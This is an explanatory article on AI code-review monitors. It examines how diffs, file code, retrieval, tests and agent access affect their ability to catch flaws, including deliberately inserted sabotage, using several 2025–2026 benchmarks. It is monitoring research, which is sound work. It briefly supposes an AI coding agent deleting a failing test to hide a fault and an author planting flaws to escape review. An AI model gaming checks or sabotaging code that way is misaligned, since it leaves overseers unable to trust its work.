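# How much context a code-review monitor needs to catch inserted flaws

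## What a code-review monitor is shown and how its catches are counted

A code-review monitor is an AI model that reads a proposed change to a program and reports faults or suspicious content before anyone accepts the change. A team may use one to catch honest mistakes or to guard against an author, human or AI, who inserts a flaw on purpose. The monitor's operators decide how much to show it, from a few changed lines to the whole program with the means to run it. More material takes more computation to process and does not always improve the review.

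### Pull requests, diffs and automated reviewers

On the code-hosting site GitHub, a programmer edits a project on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code, and then opens a pull request, which proposes merging the edits into the main version. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists what a pull request gathers in one place: a conversation with the description and comments, the commits (saved steps of the work), the checks (results of automated tests and builds) and the changed files. Reviewers see the changed files as a diff, the list of lines a change adds and removes, with a few unchanged lines around them. Here is a small one in JavaScript, where a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

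```
 function spendingLimit(account) {
   const row = limits.get(account.id);
-  if (!row) throw new Error("no limit on file");
+  if (!row) return undefined;
   return row.amount;
 }
```

Before the change, asking for the limit of an account that had none raised an error. Now the function returns `undefined`, an empty value. The diff looks harmless, and it may be. Whether it is a fault depends on code in another file, which decides on payments:

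```
if (amount > spendingLimit(account)) reject(payment);
```

In JavaScript, a comparison between a number and `undefined` is always false, so a payment from an account without a limit, which used to stop at the error, now goes through at any amount. If the payment code checked for `undefined` first, the same diff would do no damage.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine that automated reviewers mostly follow. Opening a pull request triggers the tool, which collects the modified lines and whatever surrounding code or repository information its designers chose to include. A language model looks for problems in that material. Some tools then filter out likely false positives or rank the findings by severity. The developer receives a summary comment, or comments attached to particular lines.

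AI agents now write much of the code that goes to review. More than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Using data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that coding agents raised the lines of code added by 30% and pull requests by 23%, with no statistically significant rise in finished work. They attribute the gap to review, which took longer and sent more changes back for revision.

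Firms have responded by having AI review code as well. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer. In it, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, found that more than half of 518,000 merged pull requests reviewed by AI tools showed no human activity after the tool's review. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that the risk of severe bugs and vulnerabilities, "whether accidentally or intentionally" introduced, grows as the volume of AI-written code outgrows human oversight. They treat automated review as one monitor among several.

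### The ladder of context

Context means everything the reviewer can see beyond the diff. The kinds researchers have tried can be roughly ordered by how far beyond the diff they extend, and the spending-limit change looks different at each level.

With the diff alone, the reviewer sees an error replaced by an empty value. It can warn that some caller might not expect this, but it cannot confirm the problem, and it could give the same warning about any function that may return nothing. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice* that reading an isolated piece of a diff often leads to comments on style or syntax that miss the purpose of the change.

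The whole file adds the unchanged code around the edit. This might include a comment at the top stating that every missing limit raises an error, or neighbouring lookup functions that all raise one. Either would show the reviewer that the change breaks a local convention. Hu and colleagues supply only the smallest function or class that encloses the change, which saves space but can leave out such a comment. The payment code is in a different file, so neither version includes it.

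The next step adds the changed function's callers, which are the functions that invoke it, and its callees, which are the functions it invokes. Software can find both by drawing up a call graph, a map of which functions invoke which others. This is the first step at which the reviewer's input is sure to include the payment line, provided the graph is complete and the tool includes every direct caller.

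Retrieval automatically selects code or text to add to the reviewer's input, based on shared words, similar meaning or program structure. It can find material that no function call connects to the change, such as another function that copies the old logic or a design document that requires payment checks to reject a payment when data is missing. But retrieval only estimates relevance, so a search by wording can miss the payment line and return three other functions with "limit" in their names.

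The discussion around a pull request explains why the change was made, which is seldom clear from the code. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) introduces MCR-Bench, a benchmark whose inputs include the title, the description, linked issues (problem reports or feature requests) and comments from earlier review rounds. Suppose the only request in the linked issue is to stop the account page from crashing for new customers. The reviewer then knows what the author intended and can ask whether anything else, such as payments, depended on the old error.

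So far the reviewer has seen only what people or agents wrote. Test results add a record of what the program did when it ran. A failed payment test would expose the fault without the reviewer having to reason about callers. A pass is weak evidence that the code is correct unless a test covers an account with no limit, and the programmer who wrote the tests may not have thought of that case.

If an AI agent wrote the change, there is also a work record, which papers call a trajectory. This is the log of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs while it wrote the code. It includes steps that don't appear in the finished change. For example, the log might show that the agent searched for callers and opened the payment file but didn't edit it, or that it ran a payment test that failed and then deleted the test.

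The set-up with the most context puts a review agent, a reviewer that chooses for itself which files to open and which commands to run, in the full repository, which holds the project's complete code and history. The agent can look up every use of `spendingLimit`, then write a trial payment and run it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under roughly these conditions. Each agent gets a sealed copy of the repository as it stood before the change, the change itself, and the title and description of the pull request. Nobody tells the agent that the change contains a bug. A work record usually sits outside the repository, so even an agent with every file may know nothing about how the code was written.

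### Recall, precision and the rarity of flaws

To compare reviewers with different context, researchers need to score them. Four measures matter most:

- recall = known flaws reported ÷ all known flaws
- precision = correct reports ÷ all reports
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- false-alarm rate = sound changes flagged ÷ all sound changes

Recall and precision trade off against each other. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues combine the two in *CodeReviewBench* because precision alone rewards a reviewer for making few comments and recall alone rewards it for making many. F1, the harmonic mean, gives them equal weight. Its general form is Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall), where a β above 1 favours recall and a β below 1 favours precision. But a reviewer with 40% precision and 10% recall has the same F1, 16%, as one with 10% precision and 40% recall,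 though a team would use them for quite different jobs.

Recall also depends on how many comments the scorer reads. Yang and colleagues have the agent rank its findings, then measure recall within the top one, three, five and ten. On bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, Claude Opus 5, the best model they tested, named the known bug in its top finding in 48.3% of tasks and in its top five in 79.6%.

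Code-review benchmarks lack the false-alarm rate more often than any other measure. Computing it requires changes believed to be sound, and benchmark builders usually collect changes because something was wrong with them. Yang and colleagues measure only recall of known bugs. *CodeReviewBench* reports precision, recall and Fβ. Precision cannot replace the false-alarm rate, because it depends on how common flaws are in the sample, and sabotage is presumably rare in practice.

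A reviewer with 40% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, checking 10,000 changes of which ten contain a flaw, would catch four flaws on average and wrongly flag about 200 sound changes. If more context raised its recall to 50% and its false-alarm rate to 4%, it would catch five flaws on average but wrongly flag about 400 sound changes.

The table shows these invented figures alongside those for the same two reviewers on a sample where one in five changes is flawed. Each flagged change counts as one report.

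| Flawed changes per 1,000 | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flaws caught, on average | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% | 0.4 | 20 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 4% | 0.5 | 40 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 40% | 2% | 80 | 16 | 83% | 54% |
| 200 | 50% | 4% | 100 | 32 | 76% | 60% |

On the flaw-rich sample, the added context raises F1 from 54% to 60%, which would count as an improvement on a benchmark. Where flaws are rare, the same two shifts lower F1 from 3.7% to 2.4%. Neither result shows whether the context is worth adding, since one missed act of sabotage may do far more harm than 200 wasted checks. Trębacz and colleagues make this kind of comparison for review comments, weighing what a correct comment saves against the burden of checking it and of a false alarm. If a study reports only F1 on a sample full of bugs, an operator cannot tell from it which of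 these situations to expect.

Two per cent is also an optimistic assumption. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that its Codex agent wrote entirely, and authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments. Some of the ignored comments may still be correct, and most of the comments concern ordinary bugs. But a team that treated every comment as possible sabotage would have to investigate about a third of its changes.

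### Where the known flaws come from

All four measures require a record of which changes are flawed, called the ground truth. Researchers usually build it from human review comments, from vulnerabilities and other bugs found later, or from bugs they insert themselves.

Human review comments are plentiful, and some benchmarks use them as ground truth. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), for instance, uses what engineers wrote while reviewing 350 pull requests. But many comments are questions or matters of taste, and reviewers overlook a lot. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started from 391 problems that reviewers had raised in 200 pull requests. AI models then proposed more, 80 software engineers checked the proposals, and the list grew to 1,505. Under the original list, a reviewer that found one of the 1,114 added problems would have lost precision, because the correct finding would have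 counted as a false positive. Lists that experts draw up from scratch are also incomplete. In *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang and colleagues), different teams reviewed the same 50 pull requests in turn, and each pass found real problems that the previous one had missed.

The flaws that human reviewers missed are the worst omission for a monitor, because there are no review comments about them to collect. Such flaws also seem to be harder for AI reviewers to catch. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 79.6%, but this fell to 64.2% on bugs that people found only after the merge.

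For bugs of the second sort, researchers establish ground truth by starting from a fix and looking up which earlier commits last touched the lines it repaired. This leads them to the pull request that presumably introduced the bug. The method works for both published security vulnerabilities and ordinary bug reports. It depends on somebody having found the flaw, and it can identify the wrong change, such as one that only reformatted a faulty line. It also doesn't account for other faults in the same pull request. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) labels one defect per pull request and scores any other correct finding separately as a useful suggestion.

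Their selection of cases matters even more for the question of context, because it will tend to understate how much wider context helps. An AI model first read each fix and discarded the defects that a reviewer could not infer from the code change itself. Together with two rules for tracing each defect to a single pull request, this cut 2,294 candidates to 584. The first step could easily discard a fault like the one in the spending-limit example, which depends on a line in another file.

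Accidental bugs and the faults that reviewers comment on are both proxies for sabotage. Nobody placed these faults to escape notice, whereas a saboteur can choose where to put a flaw and how to disguise it. Measurements on them show how well a reviewer finds mistakes, but applying the results to inserted flaws requires a further argument.

Planted bugs are a closer match, because someone inserted them on purpose and the researchers know exactly where they are. Qodo, a company that sells an AI reviewer, built its benchmark by injecting defects into real, already merged pull requests. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, a critique from a competitor, objects that a language model invented these bugs and that there is no evidence they match real defects in distribution or subtlety. That objection is fair, though a saboteur's flaws need not resemble natural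 ones either. The density of the bugs is a clearer problem, since DeepSource counts 580 planted issues in 100 pull requests, or nearly six in each, which is far more than one flawed change in a thousand. The list of known bugs also omits any faults the original programmers left in those pull requests, unless someone looks for them.

Even with a sound answer key, counting a catch requires deciding whether the reviewer's comment describes the known flaw or a neighbouring one. Most recent studies leave this to a judge model, an AI model that compares the comment with the known flaw. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) found that benchmark builders had largely adopted such judges without calibrating them against people. Where researchers have checked, the results vary. Yang and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between their panel of three judge models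 and human labels on 40 reviews. In *CR-Bench-v2*, one judge matched the majority of three experts on only 71.7% of 60 comments, and the experts often disagreed with each other. Pereira and colleagues had three judge models score the same reviews. The judges agreed on which reviewers did better but not on how high the scores should be, so the difference in recall between two amounts of context, when one judge scores both, is more reliable than either recall figure alone.

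## Where the evidence for a flaw lies: a test on 200 pull requests

How much wider context can help depends on how many flaws need it. If a careful reader could find nearly all of them in the changed lines, extra files would mostly add cost. *AACR-Bench*, in which Zhang and colleagues expanded a list of 391 known problems to 1,505, is one of the few benchmarks that record how much context each problem needs. Its 200 pull requests come from 50 popular open-source projects, five projects for each of ten programming languages, and none changes more than 1,000 lines. For every problem, at least two engineers independently marked how much a reviewer would have to see to raise it, and a core team of six settled their disagreements.

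### Half the problems need only the changed lines

The engineers judged that 754 of the problems (50.1%) could be raised from a single hunk, one continuous block of a diff. Another 518 (34.4%) required the rest of the file. The remaining 233 (15.5%) required something from the wider repository, which here includes other files and the pull request's title and description. The spending-limit fault would belong in this group, since it can be confirmed only by reading the payment code.

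Other counts put the share that depends on other files in the same region or lower. *SWE-PRBench* sorts whole pull requests by where the reviewers' comments fall, and places 66.3% in the changed lines, 21.4% elsewhere in the same file and 12.3% in files that depend on the changed ones. (Its description of the categories gives 34%, 40% and 26% instead, but the counts by language add up to the first set.)

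*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) used a narrower test. A program searched 92,042 review comments on pull requests by coding agents for the names of items that already existed in the repository but lay outside the change. In one comment, a reviewer pointed the agent to an existing function, `async_evaluate_dataframe`, that suited the task better than the one it had documented. Such names appeared in 6.5% of comments. The share of comments that depend on code outside the change is probably higher, because the program missed many references and a comment can depend on other code without naming it. The odds of such a reference rose by a factor of 1.35 for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository, and most of the rise occurred between small and mid-sized repositories. Pull requests by humans showed a similar pattern.

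All these counts include only faults that someone commented on. Faults that depend on distant code are presumably easier to miss, so 15% may well be too low even for honest mistakes. It can hardly serve as an estimate for sabotage, because the author chooses where to put the flaw.

### Four ways to supply the code

Zhang and colleagues tested five models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Coder. Each reviewed the same pull requests under four conditions.

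In the simplest setup, a script copies the repository, splits the change into hunks and sends each hunk to the model in a separate prompt, along with the pull request's title and description. The model returns comments on that hunk, or none. The paper calls this "no context", but "no added code" is more accurate. The model also receives less than the whole diff in each prompt, so it cannot detect a conflict between two hunks.

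Two further conditions add the three snippets of repository code that a retrieval method ranks highest for the hunk. One method is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that search engines still use. It scores a snippet by the words it shares with the query, here the hunk:

```
score  = sum, over the words in the hunk, of
         IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

IDF    = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))
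```

Here *f* is how often the word occurs in the snippet, *L* is the snippet's length and *Lavg* is the average snippet length. *N* is the number of snippets in the repository and *n* is the number that contain the word. The constants *k* and *b* are often about 1.2 and 0.75. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long snippets lose some of the advantage of containing more words.

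Suppose a project has 10,000 snippets, of which 6,000 contain `return` and four contain `spendingLimit`. The IDF is about 0.5 for `return` and 7.7 for `spendingLimit`, so a match on the function's name weighs about fifteen times as much as a match on the common keyword. BM25 would probably rank the payment line high, but it would rank tests and other code that mention the function just as high, and these could fill the only three places.

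The other method uses embeddings. A model, here Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. Embeddings can match code that shares no words with the hunk, such as a `maxWithdrawal` function that returns nothing for unknown customers. But code that resembles the change is often not the code that the change affects. The closest match to a lookup function is likely to be another lookup function, rather than the payment line, which calls `spendingLimit` but looks nothing like it.

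In the fourth condition, the reviewer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It works in a local copy of the repository, extracts the diff itself and chooses which files to open. Claude Code runs with each of the five models in turn.

In all four conditions, a comment counts as correct if its lines overlap with those of a listed problem and a judge model, Qwen3-235B, classifies the two as raising the same concern.

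### Three retrieved snippets made almost no difference

Each cell of this table gives recall, precision and F1, in per cent. The BM25 column corrects an error in the paper.

| Model | No added code | BM25 | Embeddings | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 / 8.7 / 14.5 | 43.6 / 8.8 / 14.6 | 42.9 / 8.0 / 13.5 | 10.1 / 39.9 / 16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.1 / 7.0 / 12.2 | 45.8 / 6.7 / 11.7 | 47.2 / 6.7 / 11.7 | 3.0 / 9.9 / 4.6 |
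| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.5 / 5.6 / 9.7 | 35.7 / 5.8 / 10.0 | 36.3 / 5.1 / 8.9 | 4.8 / 11.0 / 6.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.6 / 11.3 / 16.0 | 27.4 / 10.9 / 15.6 | 27.0 / 11.0 / 15.6 | 4.7 / 11.5 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 27.4 / 9.4 / 14.0 | 26.2 / 10.2 / 14.7 | 24.3 / 10.2 / 14.4 | 4.4 / 15.3 / 6.8 |

The error comes to light when the overall recall is checked against the recall at each context level. Zhang and colleagues report both, and the overall figure has to equal the average of the three levels, weighted by 754, 518 and 233. With no added code and with embeddings, it does for every model. With BM25 it does for none. Claude's figures by level give

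(754 × 46.68% + 518 × 41.31% + 233 × 38.63%) ÷ 1,505 = 43.59%,

but the main results list 35.75% for Claude and 43.59% for GPT-5.2. The same sum for DeepSeek gives 35.75%. All five BM25 rows turn out to stand under the wrong model's name, and a separate breakdown by type of issue leads to the same reassignment. The revision dated February 2, 2026 still has the wrong labels.

The paper's main claims about retrieval depend on those rows. It reports that BM25 cut Claude's F1 by 31%, from 14.46 to 9.98, but the 9.98 belongs to DeepSeek, and Claude's F1 rose slightly, to 14.64. DeepSeek's reported rise from 9.71 to 15.59 compares its score with one from GLM's row. The reported advantage of embeddings over BM25 for Qwen also disappears. With the names corrected, no model's F1 moves by more than 0.7 points under BM25 or by more than one point under embeddings. The models ran at a temperature of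 0.7, so their answers can vary from run to run, and shifts of this size could be chance.

The snippets did not raise recall even on the problems that need other files, so distraction on the other problems does not explain the lack of benefit in the average. Pooled over the five models, recall on these repository-level problems was 31.4% with no added code, 30.4% with BM25 and 30.3% with embeddings. On the 53 security problems, which are the closest in the benchmark to what a saboteur might plant, recall was 38.9%, 37.7% and 37.7%.

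The examples in the paper's appendix suggest why. For a change to a PHP class, BM25 returned a line of plural rules from a translation file, the words `function()` and a stray number. For a change to file-storage code, two of the three snippets were a closing bracket and the single word `return`. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such retrieval is equivalent to no retrieval, and that the comments it gets right are those a reviewer could write from the hunk alone. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against using these three snippets than against showing a reviewer related code. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of retrieval methods on Go code that found better coverage when the added context came with a list of issues to look for.

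The models also found surprisingly many flaws without the context that the engineers thought necessary. The next table gives recall at the hunk, file and repository levels, in that order.

| Model | No added code | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.8 / 40.5 / 38.6 | 12.0 / 16.8 / 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7 / 43.8 / 42.9 | 3.2 / 2.5 / 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.3 / 32.4 / 36.9 | 4.3 / 4.6 / 8.0 |
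| GLM-4.7 | 31.4 / 24.9 / 21.0 | 6.5 / 6.0 / 4.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 33.8 / 22.6 / 17.6 | 4.5 / 5.2 / 5.9 |

GPT-5.2 raised 42.9% of the repository-level problems while seeing one hunk at a time. This may be partly because every prompt contains the title and description, which count as repository-level context. Many of the listed problems are also warnings that a reviewer can give without knowing whether they apply. One reference comment is a warning that `cmdOpts.SwapToken` could be nil (empty) and should be checked. A reviewer could write this from the hunk alone, but would need other files to find out whether the value is ever nil. A benchmark that gives full credit for such a warning will therefore understate how much wider context helps a monitor.

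### The agent mostly commented less

With Claude Code as the reviewer, recall fell sharply for every model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents focusing so much on external dependencies that they overlook obvious faults in the diff. They point out that DeepSeek found 39.3% of hunk-level problems when given only the hunk but 4.3% as an agent, and that agents, unlike the other set-ups, tend to do better on problems that need more context.

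A simpler explanation is that the agents wrote very few comments, between 0.09 and 0.15 per hunk, compared with 0.86 to 2.35 with no added code. Judging by its recall and precision, Claude wrote roughly 380 comments on the 200 pull requests instead of 7,400, or two per pull request instead of 37. A reviewer that writes so few comments will miss most of a long list of problems, wherever the evidence for them lies.

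The agents also lost most of their recall on repository-level problems, which would not be expected if they mainly overlooked local faults. Compared with the same model reading single hunks, recall on these problems fell by 64% for Claude, 66% for Qwen, 78% for DeepSeek, 79% for GLM and 92% for GPT-5.2. Three models lost more at the hunk level (74% for Claude, 87% for Qwen and 89% for DeepSeek), while GLM and GPT-5.2 lost almost equal shares at both levels. The agents may therefore favour problems with wider evidence, but the effect is small next to the general drop and rests on few cases, since 8.0% of the repository-level list is at most 19 problems.

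Even that tilt is uncertain, because the agent figures are inconsistent. Claude's overall recall as an agent is 10.10%, which cannot be a weighted average of its recall at the three levels (11.95%, 16.84% and 13.77%) because it is lower than all of them. Qwen's figures have the same inconsistency, and the other models' overall recall also differs from the weighted average, though only slightly for GPT-5.2. The breakdowns seem to use a shorter list of problems. For example, DeepSeek's recall on security problems as an agent is 2.08%, which matches one in 48 but not one in 53. The breakdowns may omit some pull requests, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

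The agent's instructions account for much of its silence. In the other three conditions, the model is told to give detailed feedback on each hunk, including its maintainability and readability. The agent is told not to flag style preferences, general code-quality concerns, potential issues that "might" be problems, or anything else it is not certain of. It then has to launch further agents to validate each finding before posting it. A warning that a value could be nil would often fail that standard, and the answer key contains many such warnings. The agent is also told to leave out "general security issues" unless the project's guidelines call for them, which would be an odd instruction to give a monitor.

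Whether the agent dropped the right comments depended on the model. Claude's precision rose from 8.7% on single hunks to 39.9% as an agent, so the comments it dropped were mostly ones that matched nothing on the list. GLM's precision barely moved, from 11.3% to 11.5%, and it would have scored about the same if five in six of its single-hunk comments had been discarded at random. Claude was the only model whose F1 improved as an agent. Its F1 rose from 0.142 to 0.241 on Java and from 0.120 to 0.218 on Go, but as an agent it reached only 0.081 on TypeScript. With five projects per language, these differences may reflect the projects as much as the languages.

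A later experiment partly separates the agent from its instructions. Li and colleagues, a team at Alibaba and two Chinese universities that includes several people who worked on *AACR-Bench*, ran newer models on the same 200 pull requests. They used the review commands that come with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Agent and model | Comments | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
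| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 266 | 4.9% | 27.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,200 | 12.7% | 15.9% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2,945 | 16.1% | 8.3% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 3,742 | 20.8% | 8.4% |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.7-Max | 4,260 | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,980 | 28.9% | 7.2% |

Recall rises with the number of comments at every step, even though the models differ. Claude Code is evidently not built to comment sparingly, and when it comments freely, its precision falls to about that of a model reading single hunks. Li and colleagues do not break recall down by context level, so their results don't show whether agents have a slight bias against local faults.

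Their own tool, OpenCodeReview, starts a separate agent for each changed file. The agent must comment only on that file's diff but can search the rest of the repository with a few tools that return limited output. A final check uses only the diff and deletes comments that contradict it. With Claude Opus 4.6, this set-up reached 20.0% recall and 33.9% precision from 889 comments. It processed about 385,000 tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) per pull request, compared with 5.7 million for the same model in Claude Code. Both agents could reach the whole repository, so access alone cannot explain the difference between them. But OpenCodeReview changes the instructions, the tools, the division of work and the filtering, and we cannot tell from the overall scores which of these mattered. The scores also do not conflict with OpenAI's finding that repository access helped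 its reviewer, because neither agent ran without that access.

The agent makes few comments, which could be a strength or a serious weakness in a monitor. Two comments per pull request are far easier to check than 37, but a reviewer can earn trust by being precise and still miss nearly all defects. Pereira and colleagues found that 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, were useful, but that it detected only 8.1% of known defects. *AACR-Bench* cannot show which set-up would raise fewer false alarms, because it too lacks a sample of sound changes.

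### Most of the answer key came from models

Of the 1,505 known problems, 1,114 began as comments from six models (the five in the experiment and Gemini 3 Pro). The models produced these comments through an in-house review system and through Claude Code, the agent also used in the fourth condition. Engineers checked these problems, so they are probably real, but they are limited to what these models could detect with these tools.

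The overlap between sources suggests how much this could matter. Of the 391 problems that came from human reviewers, the six models had raised only 31 (8%) on their own by the time the list was complete. Recall in the experiment is several times that. Part of the gap is due to volume, since the engineers had only 2,145 comments to check, while Claude alone wrote about 7,400 in the test with no added code. Each model may also be good at finding problems it has found before. Zhang and colleagues do not report recall separately for the human-raised problems, which would show how much this contributes, but it could be calculated from their released dataset, which identifies the model behind each comment.

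Pereira and colleagues warn of a related circularity in *CR-Bench-v2*. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reference comments, and the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, may favour wording typical of its own model family. In *AACR-Bench*, the judge and one of the five reviewers are Qwen models.

The way the list was compiled also affects the shares at each context level. It omits problems that depend on distant code and that neither the models nor the original reviewers noticed, so the 15.5% partly reflects how far the tools searched. The list is probably still far from complete. Of the 1,145 problems the models found, 1,027 came from only one model, which suggests that a seventh model would have added many more. A precision of 7% or 8% is therefore probably too low, perhaps by a lot.

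The comparison between retrieval and no added code is the least affected by all this. It compares each model with itself, using the same answer key and the same prompt apart from the snippets, so any advantage from having helped to write the key applies on both sides. Comparisons between generations of models are less reliable. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 found 28.9% of the problems with 5,980 comments, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 42.9% with about 7,400 comments on single hunks. At the same rate of correct comments, Sonnet would have found about 35% with 5,980 comments. The remaining six-point gap might come from how the agent works, or from Sonnet, but not Opus, having helped to write the answer key.

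## Adding file content and tests to a short prompt

Many of the retrieved snippets in *AACR-Bench* were no more useful than a closing bracket, so that test could not show how a reviewer performs with code that a person would want to see. *SWE-PRBench* comes closer to testing this. Deepak Kumar gave eight models the function around each change, and then an outline of the tests as well. All eight scored lower than they had with the diff and a short summary, and Kumar advises operators to show a reviewer only the diff. That advice is hard to accept as it stands because of how the prompts and the score were built.

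### Three prompts of almost equal length

The experiment used 100 of the benchmark's 350 pull requests. In 40 of them the human reviewers' comments point to changed lines, in another 40 to unchanged code in the same file, and in 20 to files that depend on the changed ones. Kumar calls these issues direct, contextual and latent. Each model reviewed every pull request from three prompts:

- The diff prompt, about 2,000 tokens long, contains the diff, the title and other details of the pull request, and a summary of the change written by a language model.
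- The file prompt, about 2,200 tokens, adds the functions that enclose the changed lines. For some changes in Go and TypeScript it also adds a "behaviour mapping", which traces how a configuration setting reaches the code that uses it.
- The test prompt, about 2,500 tokens, also adds test signatures: the test files cut down to the names of the tests and the conditions they check.

Even the longest prompt is a small fraction of the input length these models accept. The experiment therefore tests how changing the contents of a short prompt affects a reviewer, and can't show the effect of a long one.

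The instructions called for a target of four to six issues, each of which the model could trace to a specific line in the prompt. That target limits recall on heavily reviewed changes. On a change with 25 human comments, six findings that each matched a different comment would reach only 24% recall.

### How a comment earns points

A judge model, GPT-5.2, compares each comment with what the human reviewers wrote. It marks the comment "confirmed" if a human raised the same underlying issue in the same area and would have wanted the same kind of code change. A correct observation that no human made is "plausible". A comment that misstates the code, or refers to code outside the prompt, is "fabricated". Each human comment can match only one model-written comment.

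A program then compares each comment that remains unmatched, unless it is fabricated, with the remaining human comments. It measures how similar their wording is, adds 0.15 if both concern the same file and a further amount depending on the line, and accepts a total of 0.30 or more as a match. A comment in the right file may need a similarity of only 0.15, so a comment about a different fault could receive credit. When 30 of the judge's labels were checked by applying the same rules blind, 83.3% of them agreed.

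The score for one pull request is

```
s = 0.40 r + 0.25 p + 0.15 a + 0.10 q + 0.05 e
    − 0.25 h − 0.15 d − 0.10 x
```

with results below 0 or above 1 set to those limits. Here *r* is recall, *p* is precision, *a* is how close the matched comments are in meaning, *q* is how actionable the comments are, and *e* is the confirmed share of all comments. The penalties are for the fabricated share (*h*), for repetition (*d*) and for an excess of plausible comments (*x*), which starts when they exceed 70%. The benchmark score is an average that gives more weight to pull requests with more human comments.

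Suppose that human reviewers raised four issues and a model writes five comments, of which one matches, one is fabricated and three are plausible. Say the match scores 0.6 for meaning and the comments 0.5 for actionability, and take *p* to be the matched share of comments, like *e*. Then

0.40 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.25.

If one of the three plausible comments had been fabricated instead, the score would be 0.20, even though the model would have found the same number of flaws.

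### Every model scored lower with the file code

| Model | Diff prompt | File prompt | Test prompt | Recall, diff prompt | Fabricated comments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 | 30.6% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 30.5% | 35.3% |
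| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 22.0% | 19.3% |
| Mistral Small | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 25.7% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 21.0% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 22.3% | 41.7% |

With the diff prompt, the models found between 21% and 31% of the issues that humans had raised. (The abstract gives a range of 15% to 31%, but no model in the results is below 21%.)

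Adding the file code lowered every score by 0.015 to 0.055. Adding the test signatures had a smaller and less consistent effect. Kumar describes the decline as monotonic for all eight models, but both Mistral models scored about 0.01 higher with the test prompt than with the file prompt.

Kumar breaks the scores down by type of issue for three of the models. On contextual issues, which the file code was supposed to help with, adding the code lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.22 to 0.10 and DeepSeek V3's from 0.20 to 0.10. GPT-4o-mini's only fell from 0.09 to 0.08. Contextual issues make up 40% of the sample, so Sonnet's drop of 0.12 on them accounts for about 0.048 of the 0.055 it lost overall.

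The paper does not report recall for the file and test prompts and gives only an average for fabricated comments, so Sonnet may have missed more flaws, or found the same ones and made more false claims. As in the worked example, one more fabricated comment in five lowers the score by about as much as Sonnet's fell. An operator would treat the two cases very differently, since people can check and discard a false claim but have nothing to check when the reviewer misses a flaw.

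### Why the scores may have fallen

Adding the file code hardly changed scores on direct issues, whose evidence is in the changed lines. Sonnet went from 0.18 to 0.19, DeepSeek from 0.21 to 0.19 and GPT-4o-mini from 0.15 to 0.13. Kumar attributes the decline to models failing to keep their attention on the changed lines once the surrounding code is next to the diff. If that were the cause, scores on direct issues should have fallen most.

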